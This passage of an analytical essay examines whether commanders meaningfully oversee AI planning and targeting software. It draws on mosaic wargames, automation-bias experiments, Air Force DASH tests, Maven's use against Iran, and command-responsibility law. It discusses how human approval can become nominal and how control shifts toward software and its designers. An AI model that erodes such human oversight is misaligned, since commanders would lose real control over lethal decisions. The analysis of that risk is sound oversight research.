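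The commander's need for a fallback is easier to overlook. Suppose she would rate the best plan her force could carry out at 8 out of 10, and doing nothing for the next three hours at 2. The program offers plans that she would rate 5, 4 and 3. She accepts the first, because rejecting all three would leave her doing nothing. If her staff had a plan that she rated 6, she would refuse all three. A veto therefore protects her only from plans worse than her fallback, and the worse the fallback, the more influence the program's proposals have. Political scientists describe the same effect in legislatures where a committee controls which bills come to a vote.

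### The mosaic wargames

Players in the mosaic wargames could accept, choose or reject plans, but they could amend a plan only through the task orders and could not replace it. Clark and colleagues ran three games, each against a more capable opponent than the last. In the first, a US task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported the country's government against an attempted overthrow. In the second, the task force confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies, with tasks such as rescuing hostages and retrieving nuclear material. The third was the campaign in Tanzania and Kenya.

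Two teams played each game with forces of roughly equal total capability. The traditional team had the kind of force the Pentagon was planning to buy, and made its plans by hand. The mosaic team had smaller units and the program. After each turn, the organisers worked out the results with a model that always produces the same outcome from the same inputs, so they could rerun turns later and see what other choices would have done.

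Each turn, the program offered a mosaic planning cell three plans, each with a "figure of merit" to help players compare them. This number combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the criteria in the task orders. Clark and colleagues caution that it was not a true measure of the force's capability, but the teams focused on it when they chose. A player who always took the plan with the highest number would have added nothing to the program's ranking, so the players' only influence would have come through the task orders.

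The players quickly accepted the program and most of its plans. They were willing to consider unusual combinations of units, though they did not always approve them. Clark and colleagues were testing whether commanders could come to trust a machine's plans, and they treat this acceptance as evidence that they could. But they also suggest that players tended to accept the proposals "without significant question or analysis" because the stand-in program could not model the plans in detail and used very simple descriptions of the units. That would mean the players accepted the plans because they had little to examine, rather than because they had reasons to trust them.

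Both accounts may be partly right. Players came to understand the program partly by changing their estimates of the enemy or the priorities of tasks and watching how the plans changed. Some also tried to judge the plans by asking how an unusual group of units would operate, but the program could not provide that information. Clark and colleagues want future software to provide it, along with an account of how much each unit contributes to the plan, and expect this to make commanders less inclined to break up the proposed groups. An explanation designed for that purpose would help the commander understand the plan, but it might also discourage her from amending it.

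A player who rejected all three plans had to work out which change to the orders would produce a better one, then wait for another round. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that repeated reruns could take away some of the speed that mosaic warfare is supposed to provide. A commander who often used her veto would therefore lose part of the advantage that justified the software.

In the games, the mosaic teams planned faster and more consistently, and in the third game they reached their objectives after two of the three phases. The traditional team never reached its objectives, and it spent so long planning its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth. Mosaic players regarded the program's plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time refining them.

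These results do not show how much the machine's plans contributed. The two teams had different forces and faced a scripted enemy, and they also differed in size. The three mosaic cells together had more people than the traditional team, which may have let them consider more tasks, although a smaller team might have agreed more easily. Clark and colleagues also describe acceptance in words such as "most" rather than as a rate, so readers cannot compare it with how often commanders accept plans from a human staff.

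### Whether people catch bad advice

Experimenters can test whether people catch a machine's mistakes by giving them some advice they know is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most test rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether the advice would be right.

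Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, the predicted rate of switching in response to AI advice was 20 percent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that greater knowledge corrects this.

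Some of the advice was right, so switching does not by itself show automation bias. The average participant also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so it was sensible to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The same behaviour would be more worrying in a trained air defence crew.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. These percentages include trials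 in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

The cadets started out better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice aircraft right against the public's 52 percent, but the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the public switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. This suggests that training can make people more selective about which advice they follow, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on human approval.

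Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", or the rejection of good advice, in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably too high. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Advice that is right half the time at random should contradict about half of all first answers. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, the experiment should have produced roughly 520 trials with AI advice and 260 contradictions. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include cadets who were right the first time and had no reason to change their answer because the advice agreed with them. The figures for following bad advice are more reliable, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started with the right one.

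The experiment resembles a commander's work only in part. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a mosaic commander sees the program's plans without having made one. Participants could also check an aircraft against a chart, but a commander has no chart for checking whether a plan for forty units is sound. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A commander makes this error when she never asks about a unit that the program left off her list.

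People have made mistakes in war both by accepting a machine's output and by vetoing it. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification systems, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

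### Machine plans against human plans

The US Air Force has tested software whose job is closer to that of the mosaic program in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines in the second experiment produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. The Department of War says that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. It also says that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

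Six thousand solutions come to about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to read an hour's output. A commander can use such a tool only if something reduces the 300 options to a few, and whoever designs that filter has more influence over the plan than the commander's final choice suggests. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports a more measured assessment of the experiment than the official press release, with a reminder that a person still has to decide whether a recommendation is right.

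The third experiment, in September 2025, concerned complete courses of action. Seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force, with partners from Canada and Britain, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible, says in the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

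The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover such a complex scenario. People might do better on a familiar problem or with more time. The figures also come from the service that is developing the technology. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the best tool may well have been better than the people at this task.

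If so, the result makes it more reasonable to accept the machine's plans, but it also weakens the veto. A commander who rejected the machine's plan and had her staff write another would wait 19 minutes for a plan with about an even chance of being unsound. Her staff would probably also get worse at planning if they seldom did it.

Teams sometimes rely on a machine without that justification. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, during a course for staff officers at large Army headquarters. One team could use Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. Once they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a solution and received a plan that looked valid but ignored limits on resources.

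The plan anchored the team, who kept reasoning from it instead of starting afresh. They noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into play, but one of them still replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Human review worked in the end, since the players found the mistake themselves, but half an hour might have been too long in a battle.

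In another exercise, on 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They did not simply defer to the program, since their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation. But the program's output did not mention Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought the students should have considered, and rejecting the recommendation did not lead any of them to bring it up.

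Two exercises with one model from 2024 cannot establish Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that such software cannot reason about unprecedented situations. They themselves call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and a more recent model might well have mentioned Taiwan. The anchoring is more likely than that omission to persist as models improve, because it depended on how convincing the plan looked.

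### Maven in the war with Iran

The best-known recent test of human approval in war is the American use of the Maven Smart System against Iran, beginning on 28 February 2026. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and its main contractor is now the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite imagery, sensor data and information about troops to identify possible targets. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a recent demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how the system turns a detected threat into a targeting task, weighs the available forces and presents a commander with options. This covers much of the mosaic process, although a demonstration does not show how headquarters used each function during the war.

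According to the military, people made the decisions. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Bloomberg that AI tools help soldiers "make smarter decisions faster". His statement is compatible with both careful review and hurried approval. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*, which also quotes him, attributes 900 strikes in twelve hours to Maven itself in its headline, but the article does not support this, since it reports that humans "still pulled the trigger". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that a system that shortens the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, but this is a vendor's claim about his product rather than a measurement from the war.

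Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) takes the most familiar figure for the pace of the campaign from the Washington Post, and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a total for the first month. Other figures, on staffing and speed, often appear alongside these.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | The Washington Post, cited by Georgia Tech | How many of them planners had approved before the war |
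| 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks | The Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Newsmax | How many of them Maven proposed |
| 13,000 targets in a month | O'Connor, who gives no source for it | Whether it includes Israeli strikes |
| 20 people matching a targeting cell of over 2,000 | A 2024 study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, cited by Kahn and colleagues | Staffing in the war, since the figure predates it |
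| Information reaches commanders in minutes, not hours or days | Bloomberg, cited by Kahn and colleagues | How long commanders spent on it |

The figures for volume are reasonably consistent, since 13,000 targets in a month is about 430 a day, but they don't measure how long anybody spent reviewing a target. If one person had examined 1,000 targets in turn during the first 24 hours of the war, that person would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten people on duty around the clock could have given each target more than 14 minutes, and a thousand people could have given each a full day. Militaries also usually prepare target lists long before an attack. Working out the actual review time would require knowing the staffing of the headquarters and the time between proposal and approval, and the sources in the table establish neither for this war.

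These figures also can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. NDTV reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, which is close to the number of targets struck. But some options may have been alternative ways to attack the same target, and some targets may have come from older lists. So the two numbers could be similar even if commanders had rejected a large share of the proposals.

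Similar uncertainty surrounds Israel's use of Lavender, a program that identified suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the commanders' choice of threshold mattered more than the approval of each name, and the commanders, rather than the operators who applied it, would be responsible for a loose threshold.

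Critics of Maven point above all to a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The US used Maven in the war, but this does not show that Maven proposed the school as a target. Even if it did, the mistake might have come from an old database that a human analyst would also have trusted. Whether or not Maven proposed the target, approval failed if the people who authorised the strike did not know the building was a school.

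In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that although AI can speed up the kill chain, analysts must know when to question its recommendations. To do that, they need something to compare the recommendations with. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. One system may be easier to use than several, but an analyst who doubts its answer may have fewer independent ways to check it.

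*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early uses of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the US introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The timing does not establish that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, which could have raised the toll on its own. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that better information automatically makes human decisions more careful.

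### Johnson's "AI commander"

In *The AI Commander Problem* (2022), James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, argues that AI will become a de facto strategic actor in war as well as making existing weapons more powerful. He thinks that people who hope militaries can combine a machine's rational efficiency with meaningful human control neglect the psychology of human-machine interaction, the speed of future fighting and the chaotic nature of war.

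Johnson's argument depends on how these factors combine. People come to rely on a machine that has usually been right, and a fast battle leaves them little time to question it. War also regularly produces situations the designers did not prepare the machine for, so its advice may be poor just when people have stopped checking it. The officers remain formally in charge, but the machine's output increasingly determines what they do. In another article from 2022, on automating the military decision cycle, Johnson argues that confining AI to tactical tasks would not prevent this, since tactical decisions can have strategic consequences. For example, a program that only ranks approved targets might put an enemy command post first, and striking it could cut off the leaders who could agree to a ceasefire.

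The experiments give this argument mixed support. The War College team deferred to a flawed plan for half an hour, but the cadets resisted most of the bad advice they received. In the third mosaic wargame, the players accepted most of the program's plans but made the major changes of strategy themselves. People can therefore approve tactical proposals readily and still direct a campaign, at least in a game with a scripted enemy.

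The Iran war may fit Johnson's argument in a less direct way. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, software that supplied targets quickly may have encouraged leaders to measure progress by the number struck, without proposing a strategy. But leaders can make this mistake without AI, as American commanders in Vietnam did when they chose to measure progress by counting enemy dead.

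Calling software an "actor" also goes further than the argument requires. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables helped push Europe into war in 1914, because mobilisation plans depended on them and leaders felt unable to change them. Whether or not he was right, nobody would call a timetable a strategic actor. A thing can have enormous influence without anyone or anything intending the result. Johnson's evidence bears on whether software determines outcomes, and much less on whether it performs the acts of a commander.

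### What a high acceptance rate means

Johnson treats deference as a sign that people have stopped judging, but people also accept proposals because they are good. The table compares three hypothetical officers who each review 100 plans. The first approves every plan, the second rejects as many plans as are unsound but picks them at random, and the third rejects every unsound plan and no others. The comparison uses two programs, one with the 97 percent success rate of the best DASH tools and one that produces sound plans only 70 percent of the time.

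| Officer | Approvals, 97 percent program | Unsound plans approved | Approvals, 70 percent program | Unsound plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| Rejects at random | 97 | About 3 | 70 | 21 |
| Catches every unsound plan | 97 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

With the better program, the careless officer and the perfect one differ by only three approvals in a hundred. With either program, the perfect officer accepts the same share of plans as the officer who rejects at random. But the perfect officer prevents every mistake, while the random one prevents hardly any with the better program and fewer than a third with the worse one. A high acceptance rate is more suspicious when the program is known to be poor, but nobody can tell from the number of approvals alone whether anyone was judging the plans.

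The ambiguity will probably get worse as programs improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. A good record gives people a reason to rely on the program and also makes them less likely to notice when it fails. Relying on it may be reasonable if the failures are rare and minor, but it is less so if the rare failure is an attack on a school, or on a country that was not yet at war.

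Defenders of machine control are therefore right that frequent approval does not prove a commander has surrendered command. But if she could not evaluate the plan she approved, the real authority over it lay with whoever or whatever could evaluate the alternatives, even if the plan is excellent. She may have exercised judgment earlier, for instance by testing the program on similar problems and learning where it fails. She then resembles the captain who sets Aegis to fire automatically after studying when it can be trusted. Another commander may approve the same plan because forty more are waiting. Their approvals would look identical in the record, so telling them apart would take other evidence, such as how each responds to a faulty plan.

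## Who answers for the result, and who wrote the software

When an attack kills people it should not have killed, a court may have to decide who was in command, whatever the organisation chart shows. Judges have already applied the legal concept of a "de facto commander" in real cases. They developed it to decide whom to punish, so it is narrower than command in doctrine or theory. But it is unusually precise about what a person needs, besides influence, to count as a commander.

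### The Čelebići case

In 1992, guards murdered and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees at the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. Zdravko Mucić argued at his trial that no document had appointed him commander of the camp. The judges looked instead at what he did. He controlled the guards, arranged transfers and sorted detainees for release or further detention, and his own lawyers said that discipline was far better when he was present. On appeal, the ICTY (2001), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, upheld the finding that he was the de facto commander. It said courts should look to the "effective exercise of power or control and not to formal titles". A superior has effective control if he has the material ability to prevent his subordinates' crimes or punish them.

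Prosecutors also sought to convict Zejnil Delalić, arguing that a person with "substantial influence" over the perpetrators could count as their superior. The judges thought this set a lower threshold than effective control and affirmed his acquittal, according to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001).

Article 28 of the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, contains a similar rule. A military commander or a "person effectively acting as a military commander" is guilty of crimes by forces under his or her effective control if several conditions hold, none of which applies to a program.

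| What a prosecutor must show | Applied to the control software |
|---|---|
| The accused is a natural person | A program is not one |
| The accused had effective control over the forces | The program may be able to hold a unit back, but it cannot discipline a crew |
| The accused knew, or should have known, about the crimes | The program may store a report of a crime, but it has no guilty mind and no duty to inquire |
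| The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures, and the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise control properly | Only a person can owe these duties |

According to the US military's law of war manual, which the legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro quotes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), the rules on attacks bind persons, and an inanimate object could not take on an obligation.

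Of the conditions for command, the software comes closest to meeting effective control. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed crimes in the Central African Republic, the ICC's judges listed ten signs of such control. The mosaic program would show several, including the power to send units into a fight, withdraw them and move them from one commander to another, but not others, such as promoting soldiers, controlling finances or representing a movement's ideology. Appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, as ICC Forum notes, but the trial judges had drawn their list from earlier cases.

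A program that regroups forces would therefore have a power that judges treat as evidence of command. It would still fail the test because it is not a person, even if it planned an entire war. So we can learn from the legal result whom a court can punish, but very little about how much the program decides.

### When units change hands too fast to follow

Under the Čelebići judgment, a court may presume that someone with formal authority, such as the human commander, also has effective control, unless evidence shows otherwise. The prosecution still has to prove control beyond reasonable doubt, according to *Superior responsibility*, a case-law database from the IRMCT, the UN body that took over the tribunals' remaining work. In a mosaic force, the commander could use the program's logs in her defence if they showed that it had regrouped the units before she could react.

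Suppose a boat's crew fires on shipwrecked sailors while under one officer's command. Jamming then cuts her off, and the program places the crew under a second officer, who later hears about the shooting. The first officer may not have known in time to prevent the crime. If she learns of it later, she can still report the crew to the competent authorities, which judges have accepted as a way to meet the duty to punish. The second officer could discipline the crew, but international courts have generally required a superior to have had control when the crime happened, so he could probably ignore the shooting without becoming responsible for it as a superior. Mid-mission changes of command are rare in an ordinary force, but the mosaic design would make them routine.

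A commander who cannot follow her units may have an even better defence. In an earlier stage of the Bemba case, which Case Matrix Network excerpts, ICC judges held that a commander is responsible only for failing to take measures "within his material possibility". The faster a program recombines the force, the less its commander could have done, and the harder she is to convict. Taken alone, this rule would reward commanders for using software they cannot supervise.

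The usual reply is to judge the commander's decision to use the software. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, write that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that she cannot control, cannot reliably predict or has not tested. Judges have also listed postponing an operation among the measures a commander may have to take. She might therefore have to limit how often units recombine, or keep human crews out of the process. But this reply works only if she made the choice to use the software. A captain whose navy installs the same program on every ship may have had no say in it, and it would then make more sense to blame her superiors.

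Criminal liability is also just one part of the law. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* explains that a commander can violate the laws of war without committing a crime that the ICC could try. For example, those who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Spadaro notes that failing to do so can make the state responsible even when no individual is guilty.

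### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias would go further and treat some autonomous weapons as the commander's subordinates. Their examples are programs like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, where its operators could no longer communicate with it. They argue that soldiers also make independent decisions, and are subordinates because they act within an organised system of command. A commander can likewise instruct a weapon, monitor it, change its orders and withdraw it. If the weapon attacks civilians, they think the physical act should be enough for the commander's liability, even though the weapon has no guilty mind. The commander cannot punish the weapon, but she can "repress" further crimes by having it repaired or taking it out of service.

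Spadaro rejects the comparison between machines and subordinates. Commanders can withdraw or replace any weapon, even a cannon, but she argues that this doesn't make the weapon a subordinate. Control over people is different in kind because soldiers bring common sense and a basic morality to their training, and the threat of punishment can deter them. She also argues that a superior is liable only if a subordinate has committed a complete crime, including its mental element. Buchan and Tsagourias draw on cases in which a subordinate has an excuse, such as mental illness, but she replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the intent.

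Her argument also protects some commanders whose subordinates are human. If an autonomous weapon unexpectedly attacks a clinic, its operator may have lacked the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. In that case, the operator's superior has no crime to answer for. But after the first such malfunction, both are on notice of the fault. A superior who lets the operator use the faulty system again may be responsible for what follows, and might have to order it out of service until it is fixed.

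Spadaro has the better reading of Article 28, since it refers to crimes that forces commit, and a machine's malfunction is not a crime. Her reading makes less practical difference than it seems to, because she also expects commanders to understand their systems, train the operators and act on reports of defects. The main disagreement is over the first accident. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could reasonably be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, while Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thinks ordinary moral ideas about war are enough to identify someone to blame. Unpunished accidents are not unique to machines, since human soldiers also make honest mistakes that no court punishes.

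Buchan and Tsagourias's position makes the software the commander's subordinate, while Spadaro's makes it equipment. Neither position allows it to be the superior, even when it directs a human crew's movements.

### How much checking is enough

Most officers who rely on a program will never face a war crimes court, but they still need to know what to check. Buchan and Tsagourias derive minimum requirements from Article 28's "should have known" standard. Commanders cannot plead ignorance of the technology, and they must scrutinise a system's output before acting on it, but they need only know what a reasonable commander would have known in the same position.

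A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a recommendation at 02:47 to strike a target. The recommendation comes from a model supplied by an ally and has a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for the commander beyond the general test of what a reasonable commander would do.

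The article proposes procedures that units could try in the meantime. An operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second officer would have to agree to the riskiest strikes. The legal officer would ask five questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. With 30 seconds available, each question and its answer would get six seconds, so most of the checking would have to happen before the recommendation arrives. Reading out a confidence score of 0.94 helps only if the commander knows how often recommendations with that score have been right.

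In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, Filler sets a stricter moral standard. Filler likens relying on an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire based on an unverified report. The chapter also compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Avoiding AI doesn't keep a commander innocent either, since someone who refuses a more precise tool may be accepting harm she could have prevented.

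The captain's case shows that a military can hold people accountable without proving a crime. After US forces attacked the hospital in Kunduz, for instance, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Some of the supposed gap in responsibility therefore exists only in criminal law.

But the comparison also assumes that the captain could have trained her crew better. The mosaic commander can learn the program's weaknesses and refuse to use it, but she usually cannot rewrite its auction rule. Filler accepts that as machines become faster, responsibility shifts "upstream" to the people who design the rules and constraints and authorise the system's use, but some of those people are not commanders.

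### The people who built the software

The two candidates for command so far are the officer and the program. A third possibility is that the choices in question belong to the people who wrote, trained, configured and bought the software. On this view, the program carries out decisions that people made months or years before the battle, so it does not take command from anyone.

Two Dutch scholars of public administration, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described a similar change in civilian government in 2002. Officials had once decided on student grants and traffic fines case by case, but by then computer systems handled most cases automatically. Bovens and Zouridis argued that the officials' discretion had passed to the people who designed the systems and translated the law into software. A clerk could once make an exception for a student whose family had broken up, but under an automated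 system the student gets one only if the designers included a rule for it.

| Group | Choices in the mosaic design | How they could change them during a battle |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | The auction rule, the search method and which rule wins a conflict | By sending an update |
| People who train the model | Which past operations it learns from | By retraining it, which may take too long |
| Staff who configure it | The price of a drone, how far ahead to count and the default when nobody answers | By changing a setting |
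| Officials who buy it | Which product to use, how much testing to require and what the contract allows | By withdrawing it, if they have a substitute |

Such settings can contain judgments about risk, as the price of a drone did in the assignment example. Ingvild Bode (2025) likewise writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the design features of AI systems reflect their programmers' choices, which often involve values. She also objects to regulation that focuses only on the person who gives final approval, because it draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data.

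The argument is weaker for choices that depend on the battle. A grants agency handles thousands of similar applications under detailed legislation, and it has no enemy trying to destroy it. The programmer of an auction rule chose the procedure but not each result it produces in battle, and the same is true of the division of a force into cells.

Bode's own view also fits poorly with the claim that designers command. She thinks that agency, the capacity to decide and act, is distributed between people and machines and develops as they interact. If so, the decision to send a particular crew into a harbour may have no single author, because it depended on the programmer's rule, the staff's settings, the commander's priorities and that morning's bids. This is a plausible account of how such a decision is made, but it is less useful to an inquiry that has to name somebody, and a military could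 easily misuse it to excuse everyone.

Designers rarely pass the legal test either. Buchan and Tsagourias think that programmers inside the chain of command normally support the commander's control, since they don't decide when to deploy the weapon, which targets matter most or when to stop. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that programmers outside the chain might count as commanders in very exceptional circumstances, such as when a programmer controls how a weapon operates by supplying its scenarios and the officer who uses it relies on that work without question. Manufacturers and developers would not qualify, though people might be able to sue them.

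A prosecutor could instead charge a programmer with a war crime directly. Spadaro lists what this would require, including intent or knowledge, a causal link between the programming and the crime, and a connection with an armed conflict. A programmer who finished her work years before the war started might escape conviction for lack of that connection alone. Someone who deliberately programmed a system to attack civilians would be easier to convict, but careless default settings are a more likely problem.

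### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US company Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after failing to agree on limits to the military's use of Anthropic's Claude AI models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

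The talks failed. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. The company claimed that the government had violated its right to free speech by punishing it for its views on how the military should use AI, and had misused a national security law.

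The courts split over the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one unlawful. She wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", without any basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions that the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. They saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied that the law does not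 treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position" and that the department would never compromise on national security. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed, pointed to its victory in the other court, and was considering further review. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

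The judges did not decide who commands a force that uses such software. The majority's reasoning does depend on the idea that restrictions inside a model can affect what a military can do, which is the plausible core of the argument about designers. But the influence in dispute was limited. A rule against fully autonomous weapons would rule out one use of Claude, but it would not choose a target or set a priority. Similarly, an arms company that refuses to make cluster bombs limits a general's options without commanding her army.

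A defender of the Pentagon could answer that an arms company cannot alter its bombs after delivery, while a software supplier may be able to change a model on which a campaign already depends. That would be more serious influence, though being able to make such changes is not evidence of a plan to make them. The Pentagon also ended the relationship when it disliked the terms, so it kept the authority to decide what its forces would use, although replacing a model may take months.

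The case is unusual because the limit Anthropic wanted on weapons would have stopped commanders from handing certain decisions to its software. The two sides were therefore arguing partly about who may require that a human make those decisions. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses would leave that requirement to the government and the law, while Anthropic also wanted it guaranteed by contract.

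The Cove presents the dispute as an example of what happens when an AI supplier changes while doctrine is still developing. International law already requires states that have joined the relevant treaty to review new weapons and methods of warfare. The article suggests that Australia also publish a rule for repeating the review when somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. Under such a rule, a named official would have to accept the designers' new choices before a commander has to rely on them.

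### Influence without authority

Software's influence does not prove that it holds authority, and its decisions can be important even though it cannot answer for them, as the tribunals' cases about people show. Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, had tremendous influence in central Bosnia and sometimes issued orders to troops. But judges found that he was "neither a commander nor a superior", according to an excerpt from Case Matrix Network, because he lacked effective control. They convicted him for his own part in the crimes. With software, there is no person to convict in this way, but that does not reduce its influence.

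Formal authority can also exist without control. The tribunal found that Vidoje Blagojević, a brigade commander, had authority over all the members of his brigade but lacked effective control over one of them, Momir Nikolić. A mosaic commander could likewise have authority but lack effective control over units that a program has moved out of her reach. In the economists' terms, she would have formal authority without real authority, but her loss of control would not give the program formal authority.

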